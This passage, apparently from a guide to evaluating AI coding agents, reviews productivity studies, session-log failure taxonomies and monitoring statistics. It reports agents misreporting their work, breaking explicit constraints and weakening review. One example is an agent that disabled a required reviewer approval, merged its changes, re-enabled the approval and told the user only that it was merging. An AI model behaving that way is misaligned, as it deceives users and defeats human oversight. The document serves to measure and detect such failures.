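Reviewing one change at a time can't show how a project develops over several months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It identified adoption by the appearance of Cursor's configuration files, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not added them.

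The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed over the same period. If Cursor projects added 40% more code after adoption and the others added 10% more over the same months, only the extra growth would count towards Cursor's effect. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed similarly without Cursor.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | How it developed |
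|---|---|---|
| Commits | No significant change | Rose in the first two months |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Rose sharply in the first two months, then returned to normal |
| Warnings from automatic code checkers | +30.3% | Stayed higher |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Stayed higher |

At the peak, projects using Cursor added nearly four times as many lines as He and colleagues expected them to add without it. A vendor that measured only that period could report a large gain, even though it soon disappeared.

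Most of the growth in complexity came from having more code. Once the researchers accounted for each project's size and pace, Cursor projects were still about 9% more complex than comparable ones. This 9% is a fairer estimate of how much more complicated the code itself became, though maintainers have to deal with all of the extra complexity.

More complex projects later grew more slowly, but this can't fully explain why Cursor's speed gain faded. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain. Some developers may have stopped using Cursor. A configuration file shows only that someone tried it, and the gain lasted longer in projects whose developers were still editing the file.

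Unobserved differences between the groups may have affected the results, and projects in both groups could have used other AI tools. The complexity measure was designed for code written by people, and He and colleagues question whether it suits code that AI writes and checks.

The age of the tools is a bigger limitation. Cursor introduced its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, after many of these projects had adopted it. The study is good evidence that an early gain in speed may not last and that testers should measure complexity separately, but it can't establish whether a current version of Cursor has the same effects.

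### Developers timed with and without AI

Another way to measure a tool's value is to time developers doing their normal work. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The METR (2025) result applied to particular developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew well. METR was concerned that people would take it to mean that AI tools were generally useless.

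A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results, which covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

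Neither result from the second trial rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

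METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent worked on the first, which made their times unreliable. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, and arrived at a 20% speedup. Its author chose assumptions that favoured AI and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

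Such trials measure the combined effect of all failures, including the time spent checking and repairing the agent's work, so they can't show whether one particular failure has gone. For example, a vendor might eliminate invented package names but save developers almost no time if they had rarely encountered them.

A team running its own comparison can reduce the selection problem by choosing tasks from its backlog before anyone knows which will allow AI. It should also count unfinished tasks, because leaving them out could make working without AI look quicker than it was. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

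### What newer models have changed

Agents have become much better at long projects. Carlini used the compiler as a test for successive Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 wrote the one that built Linux. In METR's maintainer study, the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. A team that rejected an agent in 2025 because it couldn't finish a large task or wrote code its maintainers wouldn't accept has good reason to try again.

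How far the hidden problems have receded is less clear, because the studies that measured them used older tools.

| Evidence | Tools it covers |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues' Cursor study | Cursor as projects adopted it from January 2024 to March 2025, followed until August 2025 |
| METR's developer trials | Tools available from February to June 2025, then from August 2025 |
| METR's maintainer review | Five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
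| *SpecBench* | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models available by May 2026 |

None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 2025 slowdown and the growth in complexity aren't evidence that these models have the same problems. Vendors still can't assume that greater ability has removed them. In *SpecBench*, more capable models generally had smaller gaps between results on visible and held-out tests, but even the best had a gap.

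Developers may also give better models larger jobs. If a new model halves the gap on 5,000-line programs and a team then gives it 50,000-line ones, the team could see as many hidden faults as before. A fair comparison therefore requires running the old and new models on tasks of the same length, and separately testing the new one on the longer tasks the team now wants to give it.

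## Measuring the failure in live use and after updates

Prepared test cases can't cover everything a team does with a coding tool, so a team that wants to know whether a failure still occurs in its own work has to count how often it happens there. The team can compare the old and new versions in a trial, then keep counting afterward because the tool may change.

### A staged trial

Suppose a company's coding agent keeps editing files that developers told it to leave alone, and the vendor says the new version no longer does this. The company can test the claim on its own work as follows.

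1. Measure the old version's failure rate for several weeks before anyone switches, using the detector that will judge the new version.
2. Give the new version to a few people on projects where a bad edit is easy to undo, and extend the trial only if nothing serious happens.
3. Assign the old or new version at random, by team or by task.
4. Log the version and settings of every session.
5. Count all sessions, including abandoned ones, as well as failures.
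6. Have someone read a random sample of the sessions that nobody complained about.
7. Decide before the start when the trial will end and what would end it early.

The early measurement shows whether the failure is common enough to study. It can't replace a group that keeps using the old version, because the work changes from month to month. A team that moves from new features to routine maintenance might see fewer forbidden edits with either version.

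Assigning versions by team is simple, but sessions from the same team tend to resemble each other. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that when a developer had to correct the agent in one session, the next session in the same project also contained a correction 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one.

Similarity between sessions from the same team can greatly increase the number of sessions the company needs. If the old version fails in 2% of sessions and the new one never does, 400 independent sessions in each group give about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If each team contributes 50 sessions and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the company needs about 1,400 sessions from 28 teams in each group.

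Few companies have that many teams available. Assigning versions by task puts every team in both groups, so differences between teams largely cancel out. The company should list the tasks before assigning them to versions, to avoid the selection problem in METR's second trial.

The log should record the model, the harness version, the effort setting (how long the model reasons before it acts), the rule files, the connected tools and the company that serves the model. Vendors sometimes release an update to some users before others, so two developers may have different versions on the same day.

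Data from live use can easily miss abandoned sessions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their agent logs. The collection leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent had done. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

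Unreported failures can outnumber reported ones. Suppose developers report forbidden edits in 20 of 1,000 sessions. A reviewer reads 100 of the other 980 and finds three more. That suggests about 29 unreported failures, and a true rate near 5% instead of 2%. The estimate is rough, because three in 100 is compatible with about 6 to 83 unreported failures, but the review still shows that developers did not report every failure.

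A stopping rule for this trial might be to end it immediately if the new version deletes customer data, and otherwise after 400 sessions in each group. Without such a rule, a manager who likes the new version could end the trial in a week when its results happen to look good.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues looked for failures in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. They combined two collections of public logs, including an early release of SWE-chat, and counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did.

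GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes from the sessions. In a second pass, it discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people then checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Reviewers also rated how completely the model had found the episodes in another 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Change in share, February 2025 to April 2026 |
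|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Rose |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | No consistent change |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Rose |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Fell |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | Fell |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Fell |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | No consistent change |

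The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could belong to several categories. In one example of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but in the next message the developer reported a database error from that feature.

Over the same period, the number of episodes per developer message fell, so a failure could make up a larger share of episodes and still become rarer. If episodes fell from 100 to 50 per 1,000 messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 30%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages. The rising shares are therefore consistent with a vendor's claim that its agent misreports its work less often than before, though they suggest that agents have improved more at writing code than at following constraints and reporting honestly.

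The mix of tools in the sample also changed, which complicates both trends. Later months contained more sessions with command-line tools, which had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for tools built into a code editor. This shift may explain part of the overall fall. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line tools, and its rise was not statistically significant within either group. The rise in broken constraints was significant in both groups, so it is better supported.

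In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and reduced trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But where the log recorded how a problem was resolved, the developer had needed to object in 91.49% of cases. A low rate of damage may therefore depend on developers continuing to watch the agent closely.

### What objections miss

A developer who quietly fixes a bad line, or closes the session and starts again, leaves no objection in the log. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some failures more than others. People usually object when an agent ignores an instruction, but many correct a small coding error themselves. A count of objections will therefore understate faulty code more than it understates ignored instructions.

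Complaints are particularly weak evidence about an agent's false reports, because a developer who believes a report has no reason to complain. If the false reports become more convincing, complaints may fall while the failure rate stays the same. Complaints may also fall after a vendor announces a fix because developers check less carefully.

A developer's objection doesn't always mean the agent failed. In Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a fault after about 46% of prompts. Yet the model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of the pushback was ordinary steering, such as asking for a different layout after seeing the first one.

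Testers can use the logs to find some behaviour that developers rarely mention. For example, Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. That figure is relevant to Karpathy's complaint that models don't ask clarifying questions, but a tester would still have to find out how many of the other turns needed one.

### Reading sessions that nobody complained about

A model can judge every session, whether or not the developer noticed a problem. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used Claude Opus 5 to look for two failures in transcripts of about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own staff. One was overselling, where the agent's account would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence showed. The other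 was weakening review, such as skipping a required check or editing a test so that it passed.

| Sessions | Overselling, any | Overselling, severe | Weakening review, any | Weakening review, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case was severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one severe case, the agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its changes into the main version of the code. It switched off that requirement, merged the changes and switched the requirement back on, but told the user only that it was merging.

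The rate of overselling in SWE-chat is 1.8% under the strict definition and 34.7% under the broad one, which is about 19 times as high. A vendor could therefore accurately quote the lower rate, and a critic the higher one, for the same sessions.

The broad figure of 34.7% also suggests that objections miss many failures. False reports drew objections in at most 18% of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, even if every false report they found came from a different session. A gap in this direction is expected if objections miss failures, but its size doesn't measure how many they miss, because the two studies used different definitions and partly different sessions.

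#### How Transluce checked the judge

Transluce used a Claude Fable model and annotated transcripts to draft the judge's instructions, then edited them by hand. It ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge marked severe, compared the results with a small set of human labels, and revised the instructions. After several rounds of this, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. Transluce then reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

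These checks mainly guard against false alarms in severe cases and are a poor measure of how many cases the judge missed. Transluce found omissions especially difficult to detect, such as an agent calling its work ready without mentioning that it had skipped a required review. To catch that, the judge has to search the whole transcript for any mention of the skipped review. The severe rates for these sessions are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

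These figures may not apply to other developers, though. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of weakened review, almost half the total. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. The agent can only evade review rules in sessions that have them, and that user's projects had unusually detailed rules, which gave the agent more chances to break them.

#### Why the models can't be ranked

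Transluce's results by model appear to show progress. The judge found overselling in 34.5% of 3,741 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 17.4% of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. Even with so few Opus 4.7 sessions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for that model is about 9% to 31%, which is entirely below 34.5%.

The difference could still come from how developers used the models. They chose which model to use, and those who tried Opus 4.7 may have given it different tasks or written their rules differently. Transluce warns against comparing the models for this reason, and says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model. The large gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions shows how much rates can differ between groups of users. A company can avoid this problem in its own trial by assigning the versions at random.

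### How much of the agent's code developers keep

Measuring how much of the agent's code reaches the project is another way to detect problems without relying on complaints. In the April 2026 release of SWE-chat, 44.3% of the lines agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. By September the figure was 59.4%.

The large rise over five months can't be credited to better agents alone, because the collection had also changed. It had grown from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 68.8%, so the newer figure covers a broader group of developers and tools.

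Survival is also a poor measure of any one failure. Developers discard code because it is wrong, they have changed their minds, or they only wanted a quick experiment. They may also keep bad code because they didn't read it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, which Baumann and colleagues note could mean better code or less scrutiny. A sudden fall in survival is a reason to read some sessions, but a rise is not evidence that a particular fault is gone.

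### Quality drops after release

A sound verdict applies only to the tool as it was during the test. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
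| System prompt limited the length of the agent's messages | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation showed a 3% drop |

Opus 4.6 was available throughout, and all three changes affected it in Claude Code. Between 4 March and 20 April, it was free of them only from 11 to 15 April. A tester who ran a trial in those five days could have passed a tool that had been forgetting its own decisions a few days earlier and that received a harmful new instruction on 16 April.

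Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, and most users kept the new default. The bug in the second change was harder to notice because it only affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. A test that starts a fresh session for every trial would never trigger this bug, so a team whose developers return to idle sessions should also test resumed sessions.

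Anthropic reports that the three problems did not affect its API, the service other software uses to call the model. Testing Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have missed the problems Claude Code users were experiencing.

The year before, the faults were in Anthropic's servers. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that three overlapping bugs degraded answers in August and September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. According to Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's service, the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

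That bug began on 5 August, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, marked it resolved on 17 September. Customers could not have prevented the problem by keeping an old version of Claude Code, because the fault was not on their machines. Keeping the harness version constant removes one source of variation from a trial, but other parts of the product can still change.

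Outsiders can't inspect the servers to check the vendor's own accounts, but those accounts show that a tool can get worse while its model keeps the same name.

### What daily tracking can detect

Some outsiders now run the same benchmark on a tool every day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project that tests the latest release of Claude Code on selected SWE-bench Pro tasks. The 2025 incident prompted the project, and its operators are not affiliated with the model makers. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a similar record for both tools, with a 90% confidence interval around each day's result.

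The intervals matter because daily scores are noisy. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the tool solves about half, chance alone can move the score by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Over a week, that margin shrinks to about 5 points. To detect a three-point drop reliably, the tracker could need up to 12 weeks of results each from before and after the change. Anthropic reversed each of the three changes it made in spring 2026 in much less time than that.

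Daily trackers are therefore useful for spotting a collapse but not a small decline. Like other benchmark scores, they are also a poor measure of any single failure, so a team concerned about a particular failure can run its own saved cases every night instead. Twenty different cases a night give 140 trials a week, and a week with no failures puts an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate for cases of that kind.

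### When to test again

A team should repeat its test when any of the following happens:

- The vendor changes the model, including when an existing name starts to refer to a newer model.
- An update changes the system prompt, the agent's permissions, or how the harness stores and shortens long conversations.
- The vendor or the team changes a default setting, such as the effort level.
- The team gets the same model through a different provider.
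- Someone edits a rule file, removes a hook or connects a new tool.
- The work changes, for example to a new programming language, a larger project or longer unattended sessions.
- The vendor reports a quality problem, or several developers independently notice a change.
- The number of failures in live use exceeds a limit the team has set.

The team should also repeat the test regularly, perhaps every three months, because it may not hear about changes on the vendor's servers. It can rerun just its saved cases and a positive control, and repeat the full trial only if the results have changed.

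### An alarm rule

If the vendor claims a low rate instead of zero, the team needs to know how many failures are too many.

Suppose the claimed rate is 0.1% of sessions and the company has 2,000 sessions a week. It should then expect two failures a week on average. If failures occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more is:

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 1.7%

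An alarm at six failures would therefore go off by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. The rule catches a large rise in the failure rate quickly but often misses a small one.

| True failure rate | Expected failures a week | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.7% |
| 0.2% | 4 | 21% |
| 0.3% | 6 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 93% |

With a 1.7% risk of a false alarm each week, the company has about a 58% chance of at least one over a year, so it should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and not as proof that the claim is false. Raising the limit to seven failures cuts the yearly risk to about 21% but makes real increases slower to detect.

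To detect a slow rise, the company can add up failures four weeks at a time and set the limit at 15. This has about a 63% chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. Four separate weekly checks would detect the doubling about as often, but would have a 6.5% chance of a false alarm.

The limit also depends on what share of failures the detector catches. If it catches half and raises no false alarms, the company should expect one detected failure a week at the claimed rate, and the equivalent limit is four. A company that relied on developers' complaints and kept the limit at six would miss many real increases.

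Failures often cluster, so false alarms are more common than the formula predicts. One developer with a badly written rule file could produce all six. In the 2025 incident, once a user's request went to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. After an alarm, the team should first confirm the failures and check whether they share a developer, project or cause. It can then look in the version log for a recent change and rerun the failed requests with and without that change.
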